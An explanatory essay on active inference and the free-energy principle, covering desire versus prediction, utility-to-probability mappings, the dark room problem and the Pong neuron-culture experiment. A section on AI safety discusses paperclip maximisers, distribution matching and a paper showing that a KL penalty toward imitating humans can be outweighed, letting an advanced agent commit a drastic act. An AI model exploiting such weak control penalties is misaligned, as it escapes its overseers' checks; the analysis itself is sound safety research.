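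Defenders have a more specific answer for bodily movements. They say the brain gives more weight to the predicted sensations of a finished movement than to what the senses indicate. Suppose the brain predicts that the hand is 30 centimetres forward, but the senses indicate that it hasn't moved. With equal weights, the brain's estimate would be 15 centimetres. If the prediction gets nine times the weight, the estimate is 27 centimetres, and reflexes then move the arm to close the gap. The false belief is brief and concerns only the arm, so the brain can still know where the pizza is. But something has to determine which predictions get the extra weight. Junker and his co-authors warn that if the agent adjusts the weights as it sees fit, desire has come in "through the back door".

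The usual explanation of where goals come from is innate set points. Eli Sennesh gave a version of this answer under Alexander's essay, based on the ideas of an adviser who studies emotion. Evolution gives the brain expectations about the state of the internal organs, and experience can revise these only slightly. When fat and glucose run low, the body departs from those expectations and pizza becomes attractive. Sennesh warned that the physiological details might be crude or wrong. The general idea is plausible for hunger and warmth, but accepting it means granting Schwarz's point that goals need an independent source. It also does little to explain why someone wants to win at chess.

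### Two theories under one name

Junker and his co-authors think that both critics and defenders have missed a split in the theory. They call the two versions "optimistic" and "preference" predictive processing. (Predictive processing is a common name among philosophers for theories in which the brain works by reducing prediction error.)

The older, optimistic version explains wanting entirely in terms of predictions. An animal expects a full stomach so strongly that, when its stomach is empty, it looks for food instead of revising the expectation. Friston's simulated car, which has fixed expectations about its route, is an example of this version.

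The philosopher Colin Klein raises an objection to the optimistic version that goes beyond Schwarz's. Suppose someone predicts that they will drink water when thirsty. For this prediction to cause drinking, a spell of thirst without water must not weaken it. But if they learn that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. They could add an exception for contaminated water, but covering every such case would take a practically endless list of exceptions. Someone whose desires are separate from their predictions avoids this problem, because they can stop wanting that water without changing their beliefs about thirst and water.

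The preference version dates from 2015, when Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy. In the standard models, a table of numbers called A records which observations each hidden state tends to produce, a second table, B, records how states change under each plan, and a third, C, contains the prior preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue, which changes A but not C, so it still prefers red.

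The pizza example works the same way. Suppose an agent's preferences give eating pizza a probability of 0.9, and it expects to eat with probability 0.8 if it reaches for the pizza and 0.02 if it sits still. The KL divergence of the expected outcomes from the preferred ones is 0.04 nats for reaching and 2.16 for sitting still. Ignoring what it might learn from each plan, the agent reaches because that divergence is lower, and it doesn't have to believe it is already eating. If the best available plan offered only a 0.1 chance of pizza, the agent would still prefer pizza without expecting to get it, which Byrnes thought active inference could not allow.

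It also shows that the preference version is neither of Christiano's algorithms. Like B, it plans over future observations, but it selects for those that match its preferences and favors predictable ones only if they match.

Some of the literature blurs the distinction between wanting something and predicting it. Friston's textbook says that using expected free energy "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes active inference as making the symmetry between beliefs and preferences part of what defines an agent. But the 2026 paper *Active Inference* holds that the theory "explicitly preserves" the classical division into beliefs and desires. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also gives preferred observations a separate distribution,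 although its model then combines that distribution with everything else to infer what to do. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, treats where goals enter the calculation as a design choice. A modeller can reverse the usual arrangement by keeping the generative model accurate and biasing the approximate posterior instead.

A separate table for preferences is not enough if both tables learn in the same way. In 2021 Sajid and colleagues proposed that agents learn their preferences by Bayesian updating, and so come to prefer whatever they observe most often. Junker and his co-authors compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that they love it. In Sajid's simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned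 to seek out the obstacles. Such an agent ends up wanting what it expects, so Byrnes's objection applies to it in full. Avoiding this requires a separate learning rule for preferences, which Byrnes said the brain has, but most preference models don't yet specify one.

The pizza objection therefore defeats the optimistic version as a general theory of motivation, though predictions may still drive the last stage of a movement. It doesn't defeat the preference version, because that version includes desires, so an agent can know where the pizza is while wanting it somewhere else. Supporters can write those desires as probabilities, but doing so doesn't show that wanting is only predicting. Schwarz had reached much the same conclusion about his own repair.

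### Beliefs that make themselves true

One reviewer of Byrnes's post agreed that the brain uses different algorithms for belief and action, but thought a theory might still unify them further. The reviewer cited Abram Demski's *FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory"). Demski credits its ideas largely to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, and wrote it partly to make up for not engaging more with active inference.

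Demski starts with beliefs that affect the world. In the Harry Potter books, the wall in front of a magical railway platform lets people through only if they believe they can pass, so an agent that starts out certain that the wall is solid will never get through. FixDT therefore describes an agent's opinions with a function that takes any set of probabilities the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities of what would happen if it adopted them. The agent has to settle on a fixed point, which is a set of probabilities that the function returns unchanged. If there are several, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. Believing that the wall is solid and believing that it isn't are both fixed points, and a traveller who wants to catch the train should choose the second.

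Ordinary actions can work like this too. If a robot's motor responds to the robot's own probability that the motor will run, deciding to run it and coming to believe it will run are the same event. No false belief is involved. By contrast, "I am already eating the pizza" is not a fixed point, because believing it doesn't make it true. FixDT also keeps a utility function for choosing among the fixed points, so it unifies belief with decision but keeps desire separate.

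Demski is himself pessimistic about FixDT, because he doesn't see how an agent could learn which of its beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose an agent has settled on a bad fixed point when a good one also exists. The false hypothesis that there is no good one will never lose credibility, because at the bad point it makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis. Some fixed points are also unstable. If the robot gives the motor a 60 per cent chance of running and it runs 65 per cent of the time, the robot will raise its estimate, the motor will run still more often, and both may climb towards 100 per cent. Demski thinks an agent could learn the fixed points that attract it in this way, but those may be terrible.

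Active inference suggests a remedy: bias beliefs towards success. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than it forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their forecasts. The executives could tell them to report 10 per cent less than they expect. Demski objects that the reported numbers would then no longer be probabilities in any useful sense, and that viewers who noticed could add the 10 per cent back. He accepts that the remedy would work in some cases.

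The bias could instead go into the motor, which would read the robot's beliefs and shift them towards better outcomes before acting. But the more it shifts them, the more of the decision the motor makes. Demski says one might as well let the motor choose the best action given the robot's beliefs, as in classical decision theory.

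## Can a probability distribution do the work of a utility function?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. Active inference replaces it with prior preferences, expressed as a probability distribution, but Alexander could not see how this would work. He asked on Tumblr which distribution would be equivalent to "maximize paperclips", the sole goal of a hypothetical AI often used as an example in AI safety. A world with lots of paperclips might have a probability of 100 per cent and a world with none 0, but he didn't know what to assign to worlds with 5, 10 or 200.

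Paul Christiano thought this part was easy. If U(w) is the utility of a world w, its probability is:

**P(w) = exp(U(w)) / Z**

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each extra paperclip makes a world 10 per cent more probable, which corresponds to a utility of about 0.095 per clip. A world with 10 paperclips is then 1.6 times as probable as a world with 5, and a world with 200 is about 73 million times as probable as a world with 10. For an AI that wanted paperclips more, each clip might double the probability. Christiano said that how steeply the probability rises with each clip determines how the AI trades paperclips off against everything else.

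Taking logarithms gives ln P(w) = U(w) − ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every world, the plan with the highest expected log probability also has the highest expected utility. The formula requires the values of exp(U) to have a finite total. They always do if there are finitely many possible worlds, but not if the number of paperclips has no limit.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth later arrived at the same mapping through the theory of data compression. On his account, an agent that maximises utility is making the description of the world as short as possible, in a code where the best outcomes have the shortest descriptions. A commenter pointed out that he had rediscovered the part of expected free energy that deals with preferences.

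### Apples and oranges

One reader of the 2018 thread was still confused, because someone who values apples at 3 units and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not a 75/25 split.

The 75/25 split comes from Eli Sennesh, who suggested treating a person's rate of exchange between two goods as odds. Christiano's formula gives 88/12 instead, but the reader's objection applies to either split. Sennesh replied that someone who wants no oranges shouldn't be willing to pay for one, and tried to show that such a person could lose money. Suppose they have an even chance of getting three apples or one orange, and can improve the odds at a price of 3 units per expected apple. To be sure of the apples, they would have to pay 4.5 units. The expected gain in apples would be worth 4.5 units, but they would also give up half an expected orange, so they would end up half a unit worse off.

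But a person with these values would refuse the offer. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange when both are free may still choose the orange if avoiding it means giving up too much.

Sennesh also suggested reading the distribution as uncertainty about what ought to happen, but that reading doesn't justify a split either. A host who is 75 per cent sure that a guest prefers apples, and can serve only one fruit, should serve an apple every time.

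Christiano's mapping doesn't require the split. An apple has a log probability of −0.13 and an orange has one of −2.13, so an agent that maximises expected log probability always takes the apple. The reader's problem arises only if the agent tries to make its outcomes as varied as the distribution.

### The same preference at two scales

The commenter vV_Vv objected that utilities have no natural scale. In the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, multiplying all of someone's utilities by 5 leaves their preferences unchanged. But it makes Christiano's distribution more sharply peaked. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the distribution, because Z absorbs it.

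In vV_Vv's example, the world can end up in state 0 or state 1, and state 0 has 0.001 more utility. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B with probability 0.5. Anyone maximising expected utility picks A. But vV_Vv calculated a score of −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B, so B scored higher, and concluded that Christiano's two criteria were "not exactly the same".

This score weights outcomes by their probability under the desired distribution, whereas the one Christiano described weights them by their probability given the action. vV_Vv accepted that Christiano's weighting restores A, but said that inference doesn't normally work that way. That is true of maximum-likelihood fitting, the usual way to fit a model to data, but not of variational inference, which averages under q.

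The objection does apply to an agent that minimises its divergence from P. To see this, keep vV_Vv's two actions but give state 0 a utility of 1 and state 1 a utility of 0. Then multiply both utilities by 5.

| Utilities (state 0, state 1) | Desired distribution P | Action | Expected log probability | KL divergence from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.731, 0.269 | A | −0.323 | 0.267 |
| 1, 0 | 0.731, 0.269 | B | −0.813 | 0.120 |
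| 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007 | A | −0.057 | 0.001 |
| 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007 | B | −2.507 | 1.814 |

Expected log probability favours A at both scales, as expected utility does. Divergence favours B at the first scale, because B's even split is closer to 0.731 than A's near-certainty is, but it favours A at the second. It switches from B to A when the utility of state 0 reaches about 1.3.

Christiano replied that behaviour depends on preferences plus a "temperature", a number that sets how strongly the agent pursues them. He had meant this number when he distinguished wanting paperclips a little from wanting them a lot. He also agreed that his formula favoured actions with unpredictable results. He conceded more than he needed to, since matching the distribution favours such actions but maximising expected log probability does not.

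He suggested applying the exponential to plans instead of worlds, so that the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. He admitted that this was less elegant. In the example, the agent would choose A 62 per cent of the time at the first scale and 92 per cent at the second. The scale still matters, but A is always the more likely choice.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

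The two scores in the table correspond to two kinds of objective that Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, set out to distinguish. An evidence objective maximises the expected log probability of outcomes under the desired distribution. A divergence objective makes the distribution of outcomes match the desired one, by minimising the KL divergence between them. One formula connects the two:

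**divergence = −(expected log probability) − (entropy of the outcomes)**

For action A, this is 0.323 − 0.056 = 0.267, and for action B it is 0.813 − 0.693 = 0.120. B does worse on expected log probability, but its results are so unpredictable that the entropy term more than makes up for it. An agent with a divergence objective tries to get what it wants while keeping its future as varied as possible. (When the world has hidden states, this also gives the agent a reason to seek information.)

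Millidge and colleagues illustrated the difference with a desired distribution made from two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4. An agent with an evidence objective put nearly all its probability into a thin spike at the highest point, while an agent with a divergence objective reproduced both curves almost exactly. The two objectives coincide when the desired distribution is itself a thin spike, and multiplying the utilities by 5 made them agree by narrowing the distribution in this way.

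Most reinforcement learning uses evidence objectives under this classification. The paper proposes divergence objectives as an explanation for probability matching, a puzzling pattern in human choices. Suppose one option pays out 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. The best strategy is to always pick the first, but people often pick the second about a tenth of the time, which lowers their chance of a payout from 90 to 82 per cent. Millidge and his co-authors say that minimising a divergence produces "precisely this" behaviour, and that the extra exploration may be worthwhile in a changing environment.

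Whether a divergence objective leads to probability matching depends on what the person wants. If the outcomes are a payout and no payout, exact matching follows only if the desired distribution assigns a probability of 0.82 to a payout. Someone whose desired probability was 0.9 or higher would always pick the better option. So a divergence objective allows probability matching, but it can't be used to predict matching without an independent measure of how much people want the money.

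### Would a matching agent be safer?

Millidge thinks the distinction matters for alignment. In a blog post, *Don't argmax distribution match* (2022), he argues that an AI that picks whatever maximises its reward is exceptionally dangerous, because the reward function will contain mistakes and an option with an extremely high score may score that high because of one. He proposes converting the reward into a desired distribution and having the AI match that instead.

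If many outcomes are acceptable, a matching agent gives all of them a serious chance. Millidge explains this with the difference between a distribution's mode and its typical set. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. But that sequence almost never happens, and nearly every real sequence has around 60 heads. A maximiser aims for the equivalent of all heads, while a matching agent aims for ordinary sequences. Millidge also points out that many imagined catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, have low entropy, so a matching agent has a reason to avoid them. Because the goal is already a probability distribution, the AI can use Bayesian inference to learn it from data and account for uncertainty about the goal.

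The example of actions A and B shows a problem with this proposal. If state 1 is a disaster, an agent that matches the weaker preference accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster when it could have had 1 per cent. The entropy in the formula measures how uncertain the agent is about which future it will get, not how disorderly any single future is, so choosing at random among a million different catastrophes also gives high entropy.

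The number of bad outcomes matters too. Suppose one good world has a utility of 5 and 1,000 bad worlds each have a utility of 0. Under Christiano's formula, the good world has a weight of 148 and each bad world a weight of 1, so an agent that matched the distribution perfectly would bring about a bad world 87 per cent of the time. Doubling the utilities reduces this to about 4 per cent. But larger utilities make the agent behave more like the maximiser that Millidge wanted to avoid, and make any mistake in them matter more.

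Developers already face this trade-off when they train language models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Training rewards the model for good answers and penalizes it for moving away from a reference model, with a number β setting the size of the penalty. The ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). This is Christiano's formula with a starting distribution and an adjustable scale. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. If β is 1, the better answer becomes about 1.1 times as probable as the other, but if β is 0.01, about 22,000 times as probable.

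*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) analyses how the reward, the reference model and the strength of the penalty shape this target. It concludes that the loss of variety often seen after such training follows naturally from the objective rather than from the training process. As a remedy, the paper constructs a target distribution that covers all the high-reward answers. The variety Millidge hoped for is therefore possible, but converting rewards into probabilities doesn't guarantee it.

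### What the complete class theorem proves

Sennesh said that utilities and probability distributions are interchangeable "via the Complete Class Theorem", a result in statistical decision theory that Friston also cites often. A decision rule determines which action to take after each possible observation, and a loss function measures how bad each action is in each state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under certain mathematical conditions, every admissible rule minimizes expected loss for some prior over the states, or is a limit of rules that do.

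Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1 unit whatever the weather, and getting wet costs 10. Always carrying an umbrella is the best policy if you think the chance of rain is above 10 per cent, and never carrying one is best if you think it is lower. Both policies are admissible. Carrying a broken umbrella, which costs 1 unit and keeps nobody dry, is worse than carrying none whatever the weather, so no prior makes it the best policy.

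The theorem therefore doesn't support Sennesh's claim. The prior it supplies is about the weather, not about what the person wants, and the costs of 1 and 10 remain in a separate loss function. Nothing in the theorem turns those costs into probabilities. Sennesh added that the Boltzmann distribution, the name in physics for Christiano's formula, makes the conversion explicit. But that formula does the whole conversion without the theorem.

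Friston has used the theorem differently, to argue that Bayesian theory can describe what is rational for a person but can't prescribe it. He says that for any pair of choice behaviours and cost functions, some prior makes the choices optimal. He leaves out the admissibility requirement, which excludes the broken umbrella. Still, the umbrella case supports a weaker version of his point. Someone who always carries an umbrella may expect a lot of rain, or may expect little and hate getting wet. An observer who sees only the umbrella can't tell which, but the expectation and the dislike are still different things.

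### Could such an agent want paperclips?

Alexander ended his essay by asking whether the free-energy principle, if true, would refute the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The thesis matters to people worried about AI because it implies that a very intelligent machine won't necessarily care about anything humans value. Alexander wondered whether a working brain could have any basic goal except reducing free energy. If it couldn't, even a paperclip maximiser might have to start by reducing uncertainty, and its interest in paperclips would be added later as a hack.

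The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong answered that the principle wouldn't refute the thesis, any more than the determinism of physics would. Free energy can explain both why someone throws a punch and why they hold back. Armstrong didn't think this made it empty, since a weather forecast can also predict sunshine or snow, depending on the pressure and wind speed that go into it. Free energy needs inputs too, and he thought motivations and preferences could be among them, which fits Schwarz's point that goals need a source of their own.

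Christiano's formula gives a distribution that represents wanting paperclips, as long as the number of possible worlds is finite, and an active inference agent could have that distribution as its prior preferences. Such an agent would also try to learn about the world, but so would an ordinary paperclip maximiser, since knowing where to find steel helps it make paperclips. If the agent matched the distribution instead of maximising expected log probability, it might sometimes settle for fewer paperclips, but it still wouldn't care about people.

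Another commenter reached the same conclusion, arguing that the principle is only descriptive and that it applies only to living things, so it has no bearing on computers. The second reason doesn't fit Friston's claim that the principle applies to anything that persists.

### Beck's agents without reward functions

Beck thinks it is better to start from a probability distribution than to translate a reward function into one. In his exchange with Byrnes, which LessWrong also collects under *All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*, he says that defining an agent in reinforcement learning requires a method of inference and a reward function over actions and outcomes, while the free-energy principle requires only the long-run frequencies p(o, a).

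According to Beck, optimising a reward function produces a set of these frequencies, which is unique under mild conditions. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse and works out a reward function from behaviour. It can find a unique one if the agent observes the state of the world directly and reasons perfectly.

Beck therefore thinks the choice of approach depends on what one already knows. Someone who knows the reward and how the world works should use reinforcement learning. Someone who knows the reward but not how the world works should use a version that seeks information. If they know how the world works and have watched the agent's behaviour, they can recover the reward with inverse reinforcement learning. Beck thinks the free-energy approach is most useful to a scientist who has only the behaviour, as is usual when studying people. He says that p(o, a) then lets the scientist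 infer both the beliefs and the reward.

The umbrella case is a problem for this last claim. Two people with the same p(o, a) may have different beliefs and different dislikes. Beck himself argued this when he said that reinforcement learning conflates the two. To separate them, the scientist has to assume something about how people form beliefs. The scientist could assume that they reason perfectly, but Beck considers the brain "massively suboptimal".

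Long-run frequencies also include failures. If a smoker keeps trying to quit and relapsing, p(o, a) assigns smoking a high probability. An agent built to reproduce those frequencies would smoke, and the frequencies don't represent the person's wish to stop. A reward function can represent that wish, though someone would still have to find out what the person wants.

More basically, Byrnes wasn't convinced that anyone could write the code for an artificial general intelligence based on active inference. He thinks of reinforcement learning as a family of algorithms, not as a definition of an agent, and he asked Beck to imagine the AI's source code. Code based on reinforcement learning would contain a reward function, a model of the world and a component that estimates future reward. He assumed that code based on active inference would have generative models and probability distributions but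 no reward function. He also doubted that engineers could obtain p(o, a) by watching people, and he argued that an AI can't come to understand the world better than humans do without the kind of trial and error used in reinforcement learning.

Beck has kept the safety proposal that he put to Byrnes, but he doesn't always describe it in terms of free energy. In *Agency and Energy Based Models*, an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he recommends using inverse reinforcement learning to derive the AI's goals from human behaviour and then changing them slightly. This version uses a reward function, which suggests that the safety comes from starting with what people do and making small changes, whether the goal is written as a reward function or a probability distribution.

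Staying close to human behaviour may not be enough, however. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* examines agents that maximise reward subject to a KL penalty for departing from a Bayesian model of a person they should imitate. It shows, using algorithmic information theory, that this penalty is not a reliable way to control an advanced agent. One reason may be that a model that has learned from a limited record can't rule out everything the person would never do. If it gives some drastic act a probability of one in a thousand, an agent that commits the act for certain incurs a penalty of only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward would outweigh. The paper describes the systems of its time as too weak to fail in exactly this way, but its experiment on a language model suggests that the result is relevant in practice.

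## Do living things minimise surprise?

An animal that only wanted to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected would happen. Critics of the free-energy principle call this the dark room problem. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses it as a conversation between its authors, who speak as an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. More recently, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also raised the problem. He thinks that staying in the room would reduce surprise but would be a biological dead end, so he concludes that perception and action must have some purpose beyond reducing surprise.

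Alexander's version of the problem is harder to answer, because avoiding surprise and making one's model accurate seem to require opposite behaviour. He looked for a text that chose between the two aims and couldn't find one, though he admitted he hadn't read as much of Friston's work on the problem as he should have.

Supporters describe the dark room in opposite ways. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a dark room makes sensory input very predictable. But in the interview that Alexander quotes, Friston gives a dark room as an example of a completely unpredictable world. Both descriptions make sense, because the darkness itself is easy to predict but gives no clue to what else is in the room. A theory of action still has to specify which kind of predictability matters to an animal, and supporters have given several different answers.

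### Ways out of the room

The most common answer is that surprise always depends on a generative model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark room problem a misapprehension about what "surprise" means. The paper distinguishes how unpredictable an animal's sensations are over the long run from how surprising they are, over the same period, under the animal's own model. People expect to eat, drink and move about, so being shut in a dark room would be very surprising to them. A review of Friston's textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, makes the same reply to Godfrey-Smith. It adds that models differ between species and individuals, so someone has to work out in each case what the organism is minimising.

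This doesn't yet explain why anyone would leave the dark room. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.01 to spending a day in the dark, and divides the other 0.99 equally among 1,000 ordinary days. If the person goes out, each of those 1,000 days is equally likely, but each has a probability of only 0.00099 in the model, so whichever one happens will be more surprising than a day in the dark.

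| Choice | Expected surprise (nats) | KL divergence from the model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the room | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Go out | 6.92 | 0.01 |

Dark days are rare under the model, but each particular ordinary day is rarer still. An agent that simply minimised its expected surprise would therefore stay in, while one with a divergence objective, which tries to make its days as varied as its model predicts, would go out. So the usual answer, that the agent expects food and movement, is not enough by itself. The agent must also have a divergence objective, or its model must make a day in the dark less probable than any single ordinary day.

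Friston gave a different answer in the paper about the simulated car. He granted that in one sense people do head for a dark room, and called this "a nice description of going to bed". But they can't stay there, because they will soon be dehydrated or short of blood sugar. Since the world keeps changing, the best an animal can do is limit its surprise. A LessWrong commenter replied that this describes creatures who want only to rest in bed and grudgingly get up to stay alive, which are easy to imagine but aren't much like people. Jamii thought they sounded depressed, and pointed out that the theory also has to explain people who aren't depressed.

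Eli Sennesh's answer relies on the same innate expectations about the internal organs that Sennesh used to explain the appeal of pizza. In a dark room, nothing unexpected reaches the eyes and ears, but an empty stomach still violates those expectations. This answer resembles the first but is more restrictive, because only a few physiological expectations count and a theorist can't add a new one whenever an animal does something puzzling. It also explains why people sometimes want a quiet, boring place, since rest brings the organs back towards their expected state after the brain has demanded a lot from the body.

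Sennesh also tried to solve the problem without any physiological goals. On this second account, the brain explains its sensations by stable causes in the world. Someone looking at lunch infers a sandwich rather than a particular pattern of photons, because the sandwich also explains how lunch will feel and taste. The walls of a dark room hide such causes, so the person inside can't tell when somebody is about to knock. If the brain always allows for causes it hasn't yet encountered, some uncertainty will remain. The agent then has to explore and control as much of the world as possible, "without limit".

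Another commenter objected that this agent is no longer minimising errors in what it senses, but the errors it would expect across a whole region of its model. People seem to care about each of these at different times. They are happy to fool their senses with diet soda, but they will pay far more for a genuine Rembrandt than for a copy. Sennesh replied that the aim had only been to show how radically the effect of minimising prediction error depends on the modeller's assumptions. That is a considerable concession, because it means that knowing an animal minimises prediction error isn't enough to predict whether it will stay in the room.

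Friston's answer in the interview, that people turn on the light to resolve uncertainty, at least chooses one side of Alexander's dilemma, since it sends the agent out to explore. Alexander doubted that it picks out the right things to explore. People can be very curious about what a relationship with a particular person would be like, but almost nobody wants to know the middle letter of the Bible. (Two of his readers promptly worked it out.)

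### Which answers could be wrong?

These answers lead to different falsifiable predictions. Suppose the room is warm and safe, and someone passes in food and water. If only bodily needs drive people out, the occupant should be content to stay for good. If people care about hidden causes, the occupant should still want to know what is happening outside. If people act to resolve uncertainty, the occupant should leave as long as there is something to learn.

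The most common answer to the dark room problem predicts nothing until someone says what the occupant expects. A theorist can say that an occupant who leaves expected a more active life, and that one who stays expected darkness, as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* suggests a bat might. *The Problems with Prediction* describes the problem as a cluster of concerns, including whether a theory this general has any empirical content, and whether anyone can specify the surroundings that an organism acts to reach and show that they are not the dark room. The paper notes that theorists have more resources for doing this as they widen the theory towards the free-energy principle. But widening the theory can also make it easier to fit to whatever the organism does.

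The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone renewed the objection in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2020. Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Andy Clark replied by defending "controlled optimism", the idea that organisms expect things to go well for them and act accordingly. A theorist who accepts this idea still needs a way to find out what an organism expects besides watching what it does.

One of Alexander's readers asked whether someone raised from birth in a dark room, who thought it was the whole of existence, would still look for anything else. If people learn what to expect from experience, this person should want to stay. If the relevant expectations are innate, the person should be uncomfortable there anyway. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows for both kinds of expectation, so the theory alone doesn't predict what the person would do. A theorist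 who committed to one kind for a particular species would be making a prediction that could be wrong, and experimenters could test it on animals.

### Pong in a dish

The Pong experiment that Roman Leventov cited in his reply to Steven Byrnes doesn't require guessing what a whole animal expects. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected living neurons to a version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Several of the team worked at the company Cortical Labs, and Friston was a co-author.

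The team reasoned that if neurons act to make their input less surprising, unpredictable stimulation should work as a punishment. They should then be able to train a culture by giving it unpredictable input whenever it does the wrong thing. They predicted this from the theory beforehand, and the cultures might easily have failed to learn.

The team grew about 800,000 to a million cells on each chip, either cortical cells from mouse embryos or neurons made from human stem cells. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture to signal where the ball was. The choice of electrode gave the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Other electrodes recorded from two "motor regions". More activity in one moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.

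After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random times and places, then a pause, and then a new ball moving in a random direction.

The main experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen in 399 sessions. Mouse cells played 101 of these and human cells 138. In the controls, the paddle responded to a chip with no cells, to random noise in a simulation, or to living cultures that received no information about the game. The chips without cells were an important safeguard because an earlier pilot had shown that the system could record its own stimulation as activity in the culture, and the team had to change how it filtered the recordings.

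The measure of success was average rally length, the number of hits per miss. It rose significantly over time for both kinds of neuron and for none of the controls, and by the later period both kinds averaged longer rallies than every control group. Kidney cells, which are not electrically active, did not learn either.

The article shows the average rally lengths only in a plot, but its text gives test statistics of t = 6.15 for mouse cells and t = 10.44 for human cells. If these came from paired tests on all the sessions, the average improvement was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the improvements for mouse cells and 0.9 times for human cells. This suggests that the cultures improved fairly consistently, but not that they became good at Pong.

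Some of the human cells' improvement was also recovery from a bad start, since in the first five minutes they did worse than the mouse cells, the empty chips and the simulated noise. The cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session, so the learning may not have lasted.

### Did the cultures really learn?

Tailcalled, who had asked Leventov what active inference adds to an understanding of the experiment, found the results unimpressive. The average rally seemed to be about one hit long, and the paddle seemed to take up almost half the screen. A paddle that covers half the screen and moves at random will hit half the balls, and so average one hit per miss. The later scores looked only very slightly better than the earlier ones. Tailcalled concluded that, taken at face value, the experiment was a failure and the article was "statistical spin", but said they might have misunderstood something.

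Comparison with the controls partly addresses this. They played with the same paddle, so their results show how well luck alone would do, and the cultures did better. But tailcalled is probably right that the effect is small. Under the same assumption about the paddle, a rise from 1 to 1.2 hits per miss would mean hitting 55 per cent of the balls instead of 50.

Byrnes went further, and believes that the neurons did not learn to play Pong and that the authors made it look as if they had by "p-hacking and cherry-picking", that is, by trying many analyses and reporting the ones that worked. The data are public, but neither he nor anyone else in the discussion supported the accusation with a new analysis.

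The article does describe some choices that could have allowed the problem to occur. The team ran three pilot studies and changed the set-up between them. They did not fix the number of sessions in advance or randomise the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running. Results on the secondary measures were also mixed. In the later period, mouse cells did not miss significantly fewer first balls than the chips without cells, and human cells did not have significantly more long rallies than those chips.

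None of this shows that anyone selected the results. The p-values for the main measure are about 5 in 100 million for mouse cells and far smaller for human cells, and choosing among a handful of measures wouldn't normally produce p-values this small. A more serious worry is that the 239 sessions with neurons came from only 20 cultures. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble each other, and if the tests treated them as independent, as they appear to have done, the p-values are too small. Comparing cultures instead of sessions would be more convincing.

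Byrnes also referred to a published criticism of the article, a letter by Fuat Balcı and colleagues that appeared in *Neuron* in 2023. A reader checked the letter and found that it was only about the use of words like "sentience" and "intelligence" and did not analyse the experiment, and Byrnes agreed. Kagan and colleagues had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which is far less than most readers would understand by it. They replied to the letter in the same journal, in "Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience". The exchange matters for how people should describe the cultures, and ethicists have taken up the same questions, for example in *Playing Brains*, but it doesn't affect whether the cultures learned.

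A later paper, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use artificial neural networks, with mouse and human cultures in the same system. It found that the cultures did better when the algorithms got only as much experience as a culture gets in real time. Members of the original team took part, so this is not an independent replication. The paper also doesn't show what the cultures were learning from.

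### Did they learn from unpredictability?

Even if the cultures learned, the theory may be wrong about why. The two kinds of feedback differed in much more than predictability. The pulses after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit, came at 5 per second instead of 100, and lasted 4 seconds instead of a tenth of a second. The team chose the higher voltage partly because it should force cells to fire regardless of their state and so be more disruptive. Byrnes would guess that any difference in effect came from the shape of the pulses and how neurons respond to it electrically. Researchers could test whether unpredictability matters by following each miss with equally strong pulses in a fixed pattern. If the cultures learned just as well, unpredictability would not be the explanation.

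A second experiment, with 486 sessions, comes closer to separating the possibilities. One group of cultures received the usual feedback. In the second group, silence replaced the random pulses after a miss, and a hit brought no special burst. In the third, a miss had no consequences, and the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over time. In the later period, those that received silence still did better than those with no feedback.

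The silent condition is a small version of the dark-room problem. If the cultures acted only to make their input predictable, a few seconds of silence should have rewarded them for missing the ball. Kagan and colleagues answer that the ball set off in a random direction after the silence, so missing still made the future less predictable than hitting. That could be right, but it assumes the cultures were sensitive to what would happen several seconds later.

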